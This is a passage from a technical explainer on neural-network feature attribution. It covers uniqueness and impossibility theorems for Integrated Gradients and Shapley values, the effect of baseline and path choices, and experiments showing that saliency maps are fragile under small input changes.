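In a 2025 journal paper, Lundstrom and Razaviyayn proved four results that each leave IG as the only method. In the table, an analytic function is a smooth function that matches its Taylor series near every point. Such functions include networks of sigmoid units but not networks with ReLUs.

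| Axioms | Methods among which IG is unique | Models covered |
|---|---|---|
| Symmetry, affine scale invariance | Methods that use one monotone path | Analytic functions and ReLU or max networks, wherever IG exists |
| Linearity, completeness, non-decreasing positivity, affine scale invariance, proportionality | All methods with a baseline | The same |
| Linearity, completeness, dummy, symmetric monotonicity | All methods with a baseline | Analytic functions; ReLU and max networks if non-decreasing positivity is added |
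| Linearity, a fixed rule for products of powers, continuity under Taylor approximation | All methods with a baseline | Analytic functions |

Affine scale invariance requires the scores to stay the same when an input's units change, as when someone converts a temperature from Fahrenheit to Celsius and adjusts the model to match. The serial cost rule fails this. If department B counts its needs in pairs, both departments need one unit, so their needs grow in step and the charges change from 4 and 23 to 9 and 18.

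Together, this axiom and symmetry leave only the straight line. When every feature differs from its baseline, a change of units can turn the baseline into all zeros and the input into all ones. By symmetry, the features must then all change together, so the path is the diagonal. Converting back to the original units stretches the diagonal but keeps it straight.

The Fahrenheit example is persuasive for a table that mixes temperatures with ages and incomes, but less so for a photograph, where all pixels share one scale and "the same speed" has a clear meaning.

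Shapley values also satisfy symmetry and affine scale invariance. Only the restriction to a single path keeps them out of the table's top row, and Lundstrom and Razaviyayn justify that restriction on computational grounds. A Shapley value averages over orderings of the features, and even one ordering takes as many runs of the network as there are features. For a photograph, that is far more than IG needs. This is a good practical reason to use IG, but it doesn't show which method's scores are right.

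Proportionality requires each score to be proportional to the feature's value when the output depends only on the sum of the features and the baseline is zero. The telephone cost is such a function, and charges of 9 and 18 pass while 10 and 17 fail, so this axiom excludes Shapley values. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn concede that at first glance it makes more sense for sharing costs than for explaining models. Sundararajan and Najmi (2019), in *The Many Shapley Values for Model Explanation*, had already used the axiom in a uniqueness claim for IG. Their proof split each attribution into two cost-sharing problems without ensuring that their charges were non-negative, so it failed for the same reason as the 2017 claim.

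Symmetric monotonicity requires that if the output is never more sensitive to one feature than to another, the first must not get a higher score per unit that it moved. The axiom also applies to features of two different models, and gives zero to any feature that didn't move. The telephone cost is always equally sensitive to A and B, so the axiom requires the same charge per unit for both. The charge is 9 for both under the Aumann–Shapley rule, but 10 for A and 8.5 for B under the Shapley–Shubik rule.

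The rule for products of powers concerns functions such as x₁¹⁰⁰x₂. At (2, 2), with a zero baseline, the output is 2¹⁰¹. IG gives 100/101 of it to x₁ and 1/101 to x₂, in proportion to the exponents, while the Shapley value gives each a half. Setting either feature to zero makes the output zero, which is a good reason to split it evenly, though Lundstrom and Razaviyayn call the even split naive. The result based on this rule is also the least independent of the four, because it assumes IG's answer for every product of powers and extends it to functions that such products can approximate.

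### Why Shapley values are unique too

Shapley's own uniqueness theorem, from 1953, is about games in which players join a team one at a time. A function v gives the value of every possible team S, and the Shapley value of player i is

φᵢ = Σ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! × (v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S)),

where the sum runs over all teams S without player i. This is the player's average contribution on joining, over every order of arrival. It is the only rule that satisfies four axioms: efficiency (the shares add up to the value of the full team), symmetry, dummy and linearity.

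*Unifying Attribution-Based Explanations Using Functional Decomposition* (2024) gives a short proof that only one way of dividing a game's value among its players satisfies the dummy, symmetry, efficiency and linearity axioms. The proof starts with games whose value is 1 if every member of a certain group has joined and 0 otherwise. The dummy axiom means players outside the group get nothing, symmetry means those inside get equal shares, and efficiency means those shares add up to 1. These three axioms therefore determine every player's share. Every other game is a weighted sum of these games, so linearity determines the shares there too.

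IG satisfies axioms with the same names as Shapley's, but the two uniqueness results are consistent because Shapley's axioms apply to the game and IG's apply to the network. A network becomes a game when each feature is either present, at its input value, or absent, at its baseline value. The game leaves out everything the network does between those values. In the game made from x₁¹⁰⁰x₂ at (2, 2), each feature is worth nothing alone and the pair is worth 2¹⁰¹, so the two players are interchangeable and must share equally. The symmetry axiom for networks doesn't apply here, because the two features aren't interchangeable in the network.

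The 2017 paper has a simpler example, min(x₁, x₂) at (1, 3) with baseline (0, 0). On the straight line from the baseline to the input, x₁ is always smaller, so IG gives it the whole change in output and the scores are (1, 0). The Shapley value is (½, ½), because neither feature changes the output without the other. Sundararajan and colleagues wrote that preferring one of these answers seemed "somewhat subjective".

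It becomes less subjective once the question is definite. If the question is which feature limits the output, the answer is x₁, since raising x₂ further would not change the output. If the question is which features are necessary for the output, the answer is both, because resetting either one to 0 brings the output to 0. It would therefore be wrong to read IG's attribution of zero to x₂ as meaning that x₂ could be removed without affecting the output.

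The same function also shows that raising a feature can lower its IG score even when the output rises. At (2.9, 3), IG gives x₁ a score of 2.9. If x₁ rises to 3.1, the output rises slightly, to 3, but x₂ is now the smaller feature and x₁'s score drops to 0. The Shapley value moves only from 1.45 to 1.5. Sundararajan and Najmi list demand monotonicity as a desirable property. It requires that if raising a feature never lowers the output, raising it never lowers the feature's score. IG violates this property and the Shapley value is excluded by proportionality, so a person can arrive at either method by choosing which property to require. *Explaining Risks* (2025), a paper on financial models, treats monotonicity as one of the most important kinds of knowledge in its field and works with Shapley values.

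Economists are familiar with such results. Friedman showed that the Aumann–Shapley and serial cost rules are each the only consistent way to extend their own treatment of two users to larger groups. He also showed that the Shapley–Shubik rule has several consistent extensions, but only one that is scale-invariant and treats users anonymously. *Mathematically rigorous proofs for Shapley explanations* (2025) derives Shapley values from a different set of four axioms, which includes restricted versions of symmetry and of a condition called consistency. *Asymmetric Shapley values* (2019) argues for fewer axioms, because Shapley's four are often too restrictive for its aim of bringing causal knowledge into explanations.

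### One theorem, many Shapley values

Shapley's uniqueness theorem doesn't define what it means for a feature to be absent, so anyone who accepts the axioms still has to decide. One option is to replace the feature with a baseline value. Another is to average the model's predictions over examples in the data that match the input on the features that are present. Sundararajan and Najmi found that such choices lead to very different scores, and concluded that they make the uniqueness result meaningless in practice.

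Their clearest example is a model that outputs y² and ignores its other feature, x. In the data, (x, y) is almost always (1, 1) or (1, 2), equally often, and very rarely (5, 5). The average prediction is about 2.5, and the prediction for (5, 5) is 25. Knowing that either feature is 5 is enough to identify the rare case. The averaging version therefore splits the difference equally, giving about 11.25 each to y and the unused x, whereas the baseline version gives x zero.

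The same thing happened with real data. Sundararajan and Najmi trained a linear model on records of 442 diabetes patients, and it used only three of the ten features. The averaging version still gave non-zero scores to the other seven. All of Shapley's axioms hold in these examples, but they hold for the game, and a feature can matter in the game without mattering to the model. Such a score might be useful to somebody who wants to know what a feature reveals about the prediction, but it would mislead somebody checking that a model ignores, say, a patient's sex.

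### What uniqueness means for a map

A uniqueness theorem shows that only one formula is possible once the axioms, the class of methods and the baseline are accepted. This is useful when two methods disagree, because it shows which assumption separates them. Sarpong and Commey go further in their survey, arguing that asking which of two explanations is correct usually amounts to asking which axioms one prefers. That is fair when nobody has said what the scores are for, but one answer can be better for a definite question, as in the min example. Lundstrom and Razaviyayn also doubt that there is a single best method, and suggest that their more distinctive axioms indicate the contexts where IG is preferable.

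The theorems also require a method to satisfy the axioms on every function in a large class, but a user has only one network. They exclude a method that violates an axiom on even one function, including a function that no training run would ever produce. Gradient times input, for example, fails two of the axioms but gives the same attributions as IG on ReLU networks without biases when the baseline is zero.

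Proving that a formula is unique also doesn't establish what a reader can infer from its scores. Suppose IG gives the leaf beside the cabbage butterfly a score of zero. The theorems show that zero is the only score compatible with their axioms, for that network and a black baseline. But the network could still be combining leaf and insect as min combines x₂ and x₁, in which case blacking out the leaf would destroy the prediction.

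## Theorems on what attributions cannot tell a user

*Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proves that attributions from methods that satisfy completeness and linearity, such as IG and SHAP, are not a safe basis for predicting how changing a feature would change the output. People often conclude that raising a feature with a positive score would raise the output, or that changing a feature with a zero score would make no difference. If the model could be any function that a reasonably large network can compute, these conclusions are not guaranteed to be more accurate than random guesses.

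### One score, two behaviours

For a model with one feature, a baseline of 0 and an input of 1, completeness fixes the feature's score at f(1) − f(0). This score is 1 for both f(x) = x and f(x) = 4x − 3x². But at the input, the first function has a slope of 1 and the second has a slope of −2. A user who wants a higher output should therefore raise the feature in the first model and lower it in the second, but cannot tell from the score which model they have.

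Models that behave identically near the input can also get different scores. Suppose a function equals x between 0.8 and 1.2, and below 0.8 follows a straight line to some value at 0. The score is 0 if that value is 1, and −5 if it is 6.

The general proof works the same way. For any behaviour of a feature near the input and any score, we can construct a function that has that behaviour near the input but bends further away, so that its value at the baseline produces the chosen score. In a model with many features, we let the output depend on this feature alone. The proof needs only a narrow form of linearity. If a model is a sum of separate functions, one per feature, each feature must get the score it would get from its own function. The feature therefore gets the same score in the many-feature model as in the one-feature model.

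### The user's question as a hypothesis test

Bilodeau and colleagues evaluate a user's conclusions from attribution scores as one would evaluate a diagnostic test. The user chooses between two hypotheses about the model, for example that its output rises or falls as a feature increases near the input, by applying a rule to the scores, such as "rising if the score is positive". Specificity is the probability that the rule keeps the first hypothesis when it is true. Sensitivity (unrelated to the axiom of that name) is the probability that the rule rejects the first hypothesis when the second is true. Each is the worst case over all models that fit the true hypothesis.

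A user who ignores the scores and rejects the first hypothesis with probability t has a specificity of 1 − t and a sensitivity of t. The theorem states that no rule based on a complete and linear method can beat this:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

This follows from the construction above, which gives two models with identical scores, one for each hypothesis. Any rule based on these scores must reject the first hypothesis with the same probability for both models, so raising its sensitivity lowers its specificity by the same amount. The other features' scores don't help, because they are zero in both models.

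Bilodeau and colleagues apply the theorem to two practical tasks. In algorithmic recourse, a loan applicant wants to know whether to raise or lower a feature to improve the decision. In spurious feature detection, a developer wants to know whether the model's output depends on something it shouldn't, such as a watermark on an X-ray. They also cite a study of cancer trials that concluded from near-zero Shapley values that an eligibility criterion had no effect on the results. The conclusion may be correct, but a score near zero doesn't establish it.

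### What the theorem assumes

The theorem assumes that the baseline lies outside the range of values that the question covers, as a black baseline does for a bright pixel. It doesn't cover a pixel that is already black, but IG gives such a pixel a score of zero whatever the network does. The theorem also assumes that the class of possible models is rich enough to include the bent functions in the proof. Linear models don't meet this condition, but large enough ReLU networks do, because they can reproduce any function made of linear pieces.

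IG and SHAP satisfy both completeness and linearity, and the theorem limits what a user can infer from their scores. Some later summaries are looser, such as Sarpong and Commey's, which describes the theorem as showing that no attribution method can satisfy a small set of reasonable requirements at once. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) proves a different result under a similar name, with a computer-checked proof. When two features are strongly correlated, equally good models can rank them in opposite orders, so a ranking that is faithful to each model can't stay the same across models unless it leaves the pair unranked.

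The theorem is also about the worst case, and training isn't designed to find the worst network. The paper therefore adds an average-case result for models of the form axⁿ − x. For example, when n = 2, the input is 1, and the baseline is an equal mix of −0.8 and 0.8, the score is the output minus the average prediction at those two baseline values. If a = 1, the output is 0 and the average is 0.64, so the score is −0.64 even though the slope at the input is +1. If a follows a standard normal distribution, the score and the slope have opposite signs for about 31% of the models.

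### Tests on trained networks

Bilodeau and colleagues then tested networks trained in the ordinary way. They used five tabular datasets, including wine origins and credit approvals, and three datasets of small images: handwritten digits, clothing and CIFAR-10 photographs. On each dataset they trained ten networks and took 20 test examples. They moved one feature at a time up and down by as much as 10% of its range and recorded the output at 20 points. From these outputs they determined the true answers to the recourse and spurious-feature questions, then compared them with the answers a user would get from the scores.

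IG and SHAP performed close to random guessing in almost every experiment. Three local methods sometimes did much better on tabular data: the raw gradient, SmoothGrad, and LIME, which fits a linear model to the network's outputs on randomly altered copies of the input. On image data, every method performed close to random guessing.

The results on tabular data are the better evidence against IG and SHAP, because they show that other methods could answer the same questions. On images, the raw gradient also failed. The theorem doesn't cover it, so completeness and linearity can't fully explain the failures there. The image questions also concerned single pixels, which may have very little effect on the output. When the researchers tried smaller changes, the output sometimes didn't change within the computer's precision. People who look at a saliency map usually care about regions, which these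 experiments didn't test.

### Asking the model directly

Bilodeau and colleagues recommend stating the question precisely and then running the model to answer it. For example, a user can find out whether raising one feature raises the output by trying several higher and lower values. In their experiments, this took 20 runs per feature. IG also took 20 steps, but those steps score all the features at once.

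The number of trials needed grows quickly when the question covers every possible combination of changes. Suppose a watermark covers ten pixels, and a developer asks whether changing them by up to 5% could move the output by 1%. The paper's procedure tries random combinations and stops when it finds an effect. It can miss a real effect but never reports a false one. It also needs a known limit on how fast the model's output can change. If the output can change by no more than the largest change in any pixel, a peak of 1% must have a zone around it that is 2% wide in each pixel's value. A random combination lands in that zone with probability 0.4 for each pixel, or about 1 in 9,500 for all ten.

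The paper estimates that a 90% chance of detection requires roughly 20,000 runs for ten pixels, and its formula gives about 22,000. For 20 pixels, the formula gives about 200 million. These figures assume that the peak lies away from the edge of the range. If it is in a corner, the zone is half as wide for each pixel, and ten pixels need about 22 million runs.

A narrower question takes far less computation to answer. Two runs of the model show whether the output changes when all ten pixels turn black, although the altered X-ray may be off-distribution.

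### Methods and questions that escape

The raw gradient isn't complete, and users can use it to answer questions about very small changes. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that it separates features that matter from those that don't, without error, in a small enough neighbourhood. However, they choose the neighbourhood after the model. For any fixed neighbourhood, a flat function and one with a narrow bump just beside the input can both have zero gradient at that input.

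Occlusion also violates completeness, but the counterexamples still apply to it because, in a model that depends on one feature, it gives that feature the same score as IG. Bilodeau and colleagues leave open whether the theorem extends to the version of SHAP that averages over matching examples in the data, but they expect a similar result with a different proof.

Defenders of IG and Shapley values can reply that the scores were never meant to predict the effect of a small change. In the one-feature example, the score of 1 is correct as a measure of how much higher the output is than at the baseline. As in the earlier investor example, this is a different question with a different answer. The defence is good when the model adds up separate functions of its features, because each score is then exactly how much the output would fall if the feature returned to its baseline. It is weaker when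 features interact, as in the earlier min example, where IG gives no credit to a feature that is necessary for the output.

Critics of Shapley values reject the reply more broadly. *Refutation of Shapley Values for XAI* (2023) describes classifiers in which a feature crucial to a prediction scores 0, while an irrelevant feature has the largest score. It argues that such scores would mislead people however they were interpreted. *Towards Rigorous Explainability by Feature Attribution* (2026) gives similar examples for models that predict a number. Its examples use scores that average predictions over many inputs, so they don't apply directly to IG or to Shapley values with a fixed baseline.

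Another response is to change the scores to suit the question. *On the Connection between Game-Theoretic Feature Attributions and Counterfactual Explanations* (2023) points out that SHAP divides the model's output among the input features, while a counterfactual explanation is an altered input that gets a different decision. The paper modifies SHAP so that its scores match ones derived from counterfactuals.

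Attribution scores can mislead users even for linear models, which the theorem does not cover. Suppose one feature is a thermometer reading that includes some sensor drift, and another feature measures the drift alone. The best estimate of the temperature is the reading minus the drift, so the drift gets a non-zero score even though it has no statistical association with the temperature. *Explainable AI needs formalization* reports that IG, LRP, LIME and SHAP all give scores to such "suppressor" variables. The score is correct about the model, but it would mislead somebody who took it as evidence that drift and temperature are related.

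### A different neighbourhood for each method

Han, Srinivas and Lakkaraju (2022), in *Which Explanation Should I Choose?*, offer a reason why the gradient and IG measure different things. They show that eight methods all find the linear function that best fits the network on a set of altered copies of the input. The methods differ in which copies they use and in whether the linear function has to match the network's outputs or its slopes.

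| Method | Altered copies of the input | What the linear function matches |
|---|---|---|
| Raw gradient | Vanishingly small random noise | Slopes |
| SmoothGrad | Random noise of a chosen size | Slopes |
| C-LIME, a variant of LIME | Random noise of a chosen size | Outputs |
| IG with a zero baseline | The whole input scaled by a factor between 0 and 1 | Slopes |
| Gradient times input | The whole input scaled by a factor just below 1 | Slopes |
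| LIME, KernelSHAP (a way to estimate Shapley values), occlusion | Features switched to zero in various combinations | Outputs |

For 4x − 3x², the slope falls steadily from 4 at the baseline to −2 at the input. IG fits one slope to the whole range between them and gets the average, 1, while the gradient fits only the immediate surroundings of the input and gets −2. Each is the best linear fit to the copies of the input it uses. This description doesn't cover Guided Backpropagation, Grad-CAM or DeepLIFT.

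Han and colleagues also prove a "no free lunch" theorem: an explanation that fits well in one neighbourhood always fits badly in some other, unless the network is close to linear. This is nearly true by definition, since any linear function must miss a curved one somewhere, and a neighbourhood can be drawn around that point. The theorem still matters for testing, because the method that does best can depend on the test. On a network that predicts life expectancy, Han and colleagues altered the features that each method had ranked lowest and checked how little the output changed. When they replaced the features with zero, IG, LIME, KernelSHAP and occlusion did best, but when they added random noise instead, the gradient and SmoothGrad did best.

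To choose between methods, they propose that an explanation of a linear model should return its coefficients. The gradient and SmoothGrad pass. IG fails because it multiplies each coefficient by the feature's value, and it would pass without that multiplication. In the flat-price model, the correct result for floor area under this criterion is 3 per square metre, while IG with a zero baseline gives +180. The criterion is sensible for somebody who wants to know the effect of an extra square metre. It isn't a reason to reject IG when the aim is to divide up the price, because IG would lose completeness without the multiplication.

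The best fit may also be poor. A single slope of 1 doesn't show that 4x − 3x² rises and then falls, and the user can't tell from the score that anything is missing.

### Informative only for simple models

Günther, Szabados and colleagues (2025), in *Informative Post-Hoc Explanations Only Exist for Simple Functions*, ask more broadly whether an explanation reveals anything about the model beyond its prediction. Suppose a user knows that the model belongs to some class of functions and sees its prediction for one input. Many functions in the class would give the same prediction, and some of those would also give the same explanation. Günther and colleagues call the explanation informative if this smaller set is less complex than the set that matches the prediction alone. They measure a set's complexity by how well its functions can fit random labels at randomly chosen points.

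By this standard, a gradient is uninformative if all the user knows is that the model is differentiable. As with the narrow bump, a differentiable function can have any gradient at the input and still behave almost arbitrarily very close to it. The gradient becomes informative if both the model's steepness and its curvature are limited, but limiting steepness alone is not enough. If the steepness is limited, a developer can also make the gradient informative by guaranteeing that it changes only slowly within a stated distance of the input. Although SHAP uses predictions far from the input, it is uninformative for decision trees of unlimited depth. It becomes informative when the depth is limited. Günther and colleagues leave open whether IG is informative, because its path covers a larger region.

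The negative results are stronger than the positive ones, because even a small reduction in complexity counts as informative. But image classifiers may be able to meet the conditions, since other researchers have built accurate ones with low curvature.

Günther and colleagues respond to the objection that an explanation only needs to account for one decision, not reveal the whole function. They argue that because these methods compute explanations by probing the model at other points, an explanation should carry some information about the model's behaviour there. This is convincing for an auditor who wants to know how a model treats other cases, but someone who only wants to compare one prediction with a baseline needs less. Günther and colleagues also doubt that such explanations, in their current form, are suitable under Article 86 of the EU's AI Act, which gives people a right to an explanation.

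### Building attributions from simple functions

Taimeskhanov and Garreau (2025), in *Feature Attribution from First Principles*, think the axioms are the problem. They show that any method satisfying completeness, dummy and linearity gives scores equal to the gradient multiplied by the distance from the baseline, plus a remainder that is small if the function has little curvature. They conclude that the axioms push every method towards gradient times input, and that these methods could share its faults.

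The theorem supports this only for nearly linear functions. For 4x − 3x², the gradient part is −2 and the score is 1, so the remainder is 3 and the two have opposite signs. The bound on the remainder grows with the number of features, so it can be very loose for images. Taimeskhanov and Garreau suggest extending the theorem to ReLU networks by smoothing out the kinks, but the bound weakens as the smoothed network gets closer to the original, because its bends get sharper.

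The bound also requires that small changes in the function cause only small changes in the scores, and IG doesn't meet this condition. For example, the function 0.001 × sin(k(x₁ − x₂)) always stays between −0.001 and 0.001. At (1, 1) with a zero baseline, IG gives it scores of 0.001k and −0.001k, which grow without limit in magnitude as k increases.

Their alternative keeps linearity and drops the other axioms. It starts with functions so simple that the attribution seems obvious. Each takes two features, x₁ and x₂, between 0 and 1, and equals 1 inside a rectangle and 0 outside it. A feature gets a positive score if its value falls within the rectangle's range for that feature. The score is larger if the rectangle is long in the other direction, since the other feature then matters less. A grid of small rectangles can approximate any continuous function, and by linearity the function's scores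 are the sums of the rectangles' scores. As the grid gets finer, the score for x₁ approaches the average output when x₁ keeps its value and x₂ varies over its whole range.

Other starting scores lead to other methods. In each case, a feature's score is a weighted sum of the model's outputs across the input space, so choosing a method means choosing the weights. For ReLU networks, Taimeskhanov and Garreau derive an exact formula that sums one term for each region where the network is linear.

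Without the axioms, an unused feature can get as much credit as the one that determines the output. Suppose the model is 4x₁ − 3x₁², which ignores x₂, and the input has x₁ = 1. The score for x₁ is 1, but the score for x₂ is the average output over all values of x₁, which is also 1. Subtracting the average output from every score would correct the score for x₂ but reduce the score for x₁ to 0. The original weights don't solve the problem of small changes either, because x₁ also gets a score of 1 when the model outputs x₁.

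The framework does allow weights that solve it. One choice gives the output at the input a weight of +1 and the output with x₁ lowered to 0.9 a weight of −1. The score for x₁ is then 0.1 for the rising model and −0.17 for the falling one. This amounts to querying the model directly, as Bilodeau and colleagues recommend, and it works because someone chose the weights for a particular question. Taimeskhanov and Garreau begin to work out how to find the best weights automatically, but their result requires knowing in advance which features matter.

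## Experiments that change the baseline or nudge the input

The theorems on what users can infer treat the input and the baseline as given. Another way to test a method is to make a change that seems unimportant, such as using a different number for black or adding faint noise to the input, and compute the scores again. In these experiments the prediction stays the same, but the saliency map often changes.

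### Shifting all the data

*The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (Kindermans, Hooker and colleagues, 2017) proposed an axiom called input invariance, which requires a saliency method to respond to changes in the input the same way the model does. If a change doesn't affect the model, the map should stay the same.

Suppose a network outputs 2x and the input is x = 1, so the prediction is 2. If we store the data with 1 subtracted from every value, the input becomes 0, and a network that outputs 2x + 2 makes the same prediction. The gradient is still 2, but gradient times input falls from 2 × 1 = 2 to 2 × 0 = 0.

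The same method works for a deep network. If every image shifts by a pattern m, subtracting w·m from the bias of each first-layer unit with weights w cancels the shift, and nothing changes in the later layers. Implementation invariance doesn't cover this case, because the two networks compute different functions of their inputs.

Kindermans and colleagues tried this on handwritten digits, with pixels from 0 to 1 for one network and from −1 to 0 for the other. Both networks were 98.3% accurate. The raw gradient and Guided Backpropagation gave identical maps for the two networks, while gradient times input and LRP did not. IG gave different maps with a baseline of zeros, but identical maps when the baseline was the darkest pixel value in the data. SmoothGrad gave identical maps exactly when the method it was applied to did.

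IG with a black baseline also failed when the shift varied across the image. When the researchers added a checkered pattern to every image, the checks appeared in IG's map. They then worked backwards from a drawing of a cat to find a shift that made the maps for a digit show the cat. Of the attribution methods in this test, only PatternAttribution was unaffected, because it estimates its reference point from how the data vary.

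The obvious reply is to shift the baseline with the data. In the example above, the old zero is −1 in the new format, and IG from −1 to 0 gives 2 × 1 = 2, as before. In *Maximum Entropy Baseline for Integrated Gradients*, Tan (2022) called it unfair to compare a black baseline that moves with the data to a zero baseline that doesn't. Moving the zero baseline restored the original map when the shift was uniform.

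Tan could not restore the map after a cross-shaped shift. IG satisfies affine scale invariance, so its scores stay the same when the input, baseline and network all shift together, whatever the pattern of the shift. The discrepancy must therefore come from the set-up of the experiment, not from IG.

The reply is a good defence of IG, but it only helps a user who knows how the data was prepared. Kindermans and colleagues accept that normalising the data to undo the shift would fix many of the methods, but object that this solves only one case. They also point out that although anyone would notice a cat on a digit, a similar distortion in an audio model could be missed. Gradient times input has a more serious problem because it has no adjustable baseline. It compares each pixel with whatever colour the data format stores as zero.

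### What the baseline decides

Even without a change of format, the baseline can decide which feature gets the credit. Take f = x₁ × x₂ at (1, 1), where the output is 1:

| Baseline | Output at the baseline | IG score for x₁ | IG score for x₂ |
|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 0) | 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 |
| (0.5, 0) | 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 |
| (1, 0) | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| (0, 1) | 0 | 1 | 0 |

Completeness holds in every row, so it doesn't help choose between the baselines. The usual advice to pick a baseline with a neutral prediction doesn't help either, since the output is 0 at all four. The scores in each row are correct, but they measure the effect of a different change to the input. With a baseline of (1, 0), for example, x₁ is already present, so the scores measure the effect of adding x₂.

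*Explainable AI for Geoscientific Regression* (2026) says an explicit baseline may be an advantage, because it makes clear what question is being asked. The paper also warns about baselines that could never occur in nature. It tested IG on the Lorenz system, a simple chaotic model with three variables, using the average state as the baseline. IG gave all three variables little credit near the centre of the system's range, where the input is close to the average.

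A black baseline has the same effect on dark pixels, and a fully black pixel always scores zero. As Lundstrom and colleagues point out, this is a problem if the network recognises a blackbird by its black feathers. Sturmfels, Lundberg and Lee (2020) give a medical example in *Visualizing the Impact of Feature Attribution Baselines*. A blood sugar level of 0 would be fatal, but with a baseline of zeros it would get no credit for a prediction that the patient is in danger. Any single-colour baseline gives a score of zero to pixels of that colour, so a white baseline would cause the same problem for white birds.

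### Other baselines

One remedy is to average the IG maps computed from a black baseline and a white one. A black pixel, which scores zero against black, gets half of its score against white. The averaged scores add up to the prediction minus the average prediction for the two blank images. Averaging them equally assumes that both blanks represent absence equally well.

Expected gradients, a method by Erion and colleagues, uses randomly chosen training images as baselines. For each baseline x′, it picks a random point on the line from x′ to the input x, computes the gradient there, and multiplies it by x − x′. It averages the results over many draws to get the scores. The scores add up to the difference between the prediction for this image and the average prediction for the training images, so they show what makes this image different from a typical one.

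Expected gradients replaces a missing pixel with the value from another photograph. It needs more samples than IG to satisfy completeness closely. The images along the line are blends of two photographs, and Sturmfels and colleagues note that such blends also fall outside the training distribution. *Local Path Integration for Attribution* (2023) criticises the method for often giving too much credit to irrelevant background. As with the leaf beside the butterfly, this is a fault only if the network ignores the background.

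Baseline images can also be chosen to answer a narrower question. *Contrastive Integrated Gradients* (2025), which explains classifications of pathology slides, takes its baseline for a tumour slide from slides without tumours. The scores then reflect what distinguishes the slide from healthy tissue, and the paper reports clearer maps.

Tan proposes searching for the input that makes the network's prediction most uncertain and using it as the baseline. On small synthetic tables with known relevant features, IG's attributions were most accurate with baselines near that input. This method treats an uncertain prediction as a sign that the input lacks information, and many inputs may produce equally uncertain predictions.

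### Other paths

Blur IG, from *Attribution in Scale and Space* (Xu, Venugopalan and Sundararajan, 2020), changes the path. It starts from a heavily blurred copy of the image and adds up gradients as the image gradually comes into focus. Xu and colleagues wanted each step away from the original image to only remove information. Noise baselines can add shapes that are not in the image, and they blame this for a map that highlighted spurious spots around a starfish. Under their conditions, Gaussian blur is the only smoothing that never strengthens a local peak or dip in brightness.

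Blur IG uses the most blurred image as a baseline, although Xu and colleagues say the method needs none. The choice of baseline affects the map. For a photograph of a baboon, IG highlighted the pink face when the baseline was a grey version of the photograph and the lighter parts when the baseline was black. Blur IG highlighted the outline of the head and limbs.

*Guided Integrated Gradients* keeps the black baseline but uses the network's gradients to choose the path. At each step, it finds the 10% of unfinished pixels with the smallest gradients and moves only those towards their final values. This rests on the assumption that large gradients along the way are mostly noise. Black pixels start at their final values and never move, so the blackbird still scores zero.

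The paper compared these options by how well their maps matched regions that people had marked. In the table, a score of 0.5 is chance, and 1 means every marked pixel outscored every unmarked one.

| Method | ImageNet photographs | Retina images |
|---|---|---|
| Edge detector, which ignores the network | 0.610 | 0.643 |
| IG, black baseline | 0.655 | 0.833 |
| IG, black and white | 0.667 | 0.824 |
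| IG, two random baselines | 0.689 | 0.791 |
| Blur IG | 0.662 | 0.830 |
| Guided IG, black baseline | 0.712 | 0.619 |
| Guided IG, tied to the straight line at 20 points | 0.696 | 0.863 |

Random baselines raised scores on photographs but lowered them on retinal images. Guided IG scored highest on photographs, but on retinal images it scored below the edge detector until the researchers kept its path close to the straight line. These scores measure plausibility, not faithfulness. On photographs, the edge detector scored within 0.05 of IG with a black baseline.

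Sturmfels and colleagues compared baselines on 1,000 correctly classified images by replacing the pixels that scored highest under each baseline and measuring how far the network's output fell. They replaced the pixels with either an average value or a blurred version. Baselines from the training images and from uniform random noise beat most others. A blurred baseline did equally well when the replacement was also a blur, which suggests that the test partly favours baselines that match the replacement. When they instead covered a box around the centre of each map's scores, all the baselines did about equally well and only slightly better than random scores. They declined to name a best baseline.

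Kim, Lee and colleagues (2026) propose a new path from baseline to image in *Spectral Integrated Gradients for Coarse-to-Fine Feature Attribution*. They use a standard matrix decomposition to separate the difference between the two into layers, and add the strongest layers first. They assume that strong layers carry the structure of the image and faint ones are mostly detail and noise.

Kim and colleagues say that their method keeps all of IG's axiomatic guarantees, but its path can double back. Consider an image of four pixels, with brightness 1 and 0.5 in the top row and 0.5 and 0 in the bottom row. The black pixel brightens to about 0.18 as the method adds the first layer, then returns to 0 as it adds the second. A black pixel can therefore get a score, which may help with blackbirds. But the method violates non-decreasing positivity, the axiom that ruled out paths that double back in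 the corrected uniqueness theorem. For example, if the network multiplies the black pixel by the one above it, the black pixel gets a negative score.

Since no baseline or path suits every purpose, the reporting checklist in Sarpong and Commey's survey asks studies to state which ones they used.

### Tiny changes to one image

Ghorbani, Abid and Zou (2017), in *Interpretation of Neural Networks is Fragile*, kept the baseline fixed and altered the photograph. They took 512 ImageNet photographs that a network had classified correctly and changed each pixel by at most 8 brightness levels, which is very hard to see. As a control, they moved each pixel up or down at random. In the attacks, they took up to 300 small steps in whichever direction changed the map most, then kept the version whose map had changed most while the network still gave the original label.

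With random changes alone, fewer than 30% of the 1,000 highest-scoring pixels stayed in the top 1,000 on average, whether the method was the raw gradient, DeepLIFT or IG. The attacks disturbed the maps far more, although the network's confidence hardly changed. One of them moved the highlighted area from a trailer truck to the cloud above it. IG was the hardest of the three methods to attack.

The 30% figure probably overstates the change a viewer would notice. In a 224 × 224 photograph, the top 1,000 pixels are only 2% of the pixels, and a high score that moves to the next pixel counts as lost. Ghorbani and colleagues found that the distance the map's centre moved matched the visible change better. The truck example doesn't depend on this measure, since the map moved to a different object.

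Attacks do more than random noise because many small changes can add up. Suppose a network's output is g(w·x), where g is a curve and each of n pixels has a weight of 1/√n. Raising every pixel by ε moves w·x by ε√n, but random changes of the same size typically move it by about ε. With 50,176 pixels, the attack moves it about 224 times as far, which may be enough to reach a part of the curve with a different slope.

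In this simple model, the attack also changes the prediction. In deeper networks, an attack can change the map without changing the prediction. On 1,000 small photographs, Ghorbani and colleagues compared the input direction that changed the map fastest with the one that changed the prediction fastest, and found that the two could be at right angles.

### When IG's scores can jump

A function is Lipschitz continuous if there is a fixed limit on how fast it can change: moving the input by a distance d changes the result by at most K × d. Lundstrom and colleagues worked out when this holds for IG. If the network's gradient is itself Lipschitz continuous with constant L, and the gradient for feature i never exceeds M in size, then the limit for that feature's score is

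K = M + (range of the feature) × L/2.

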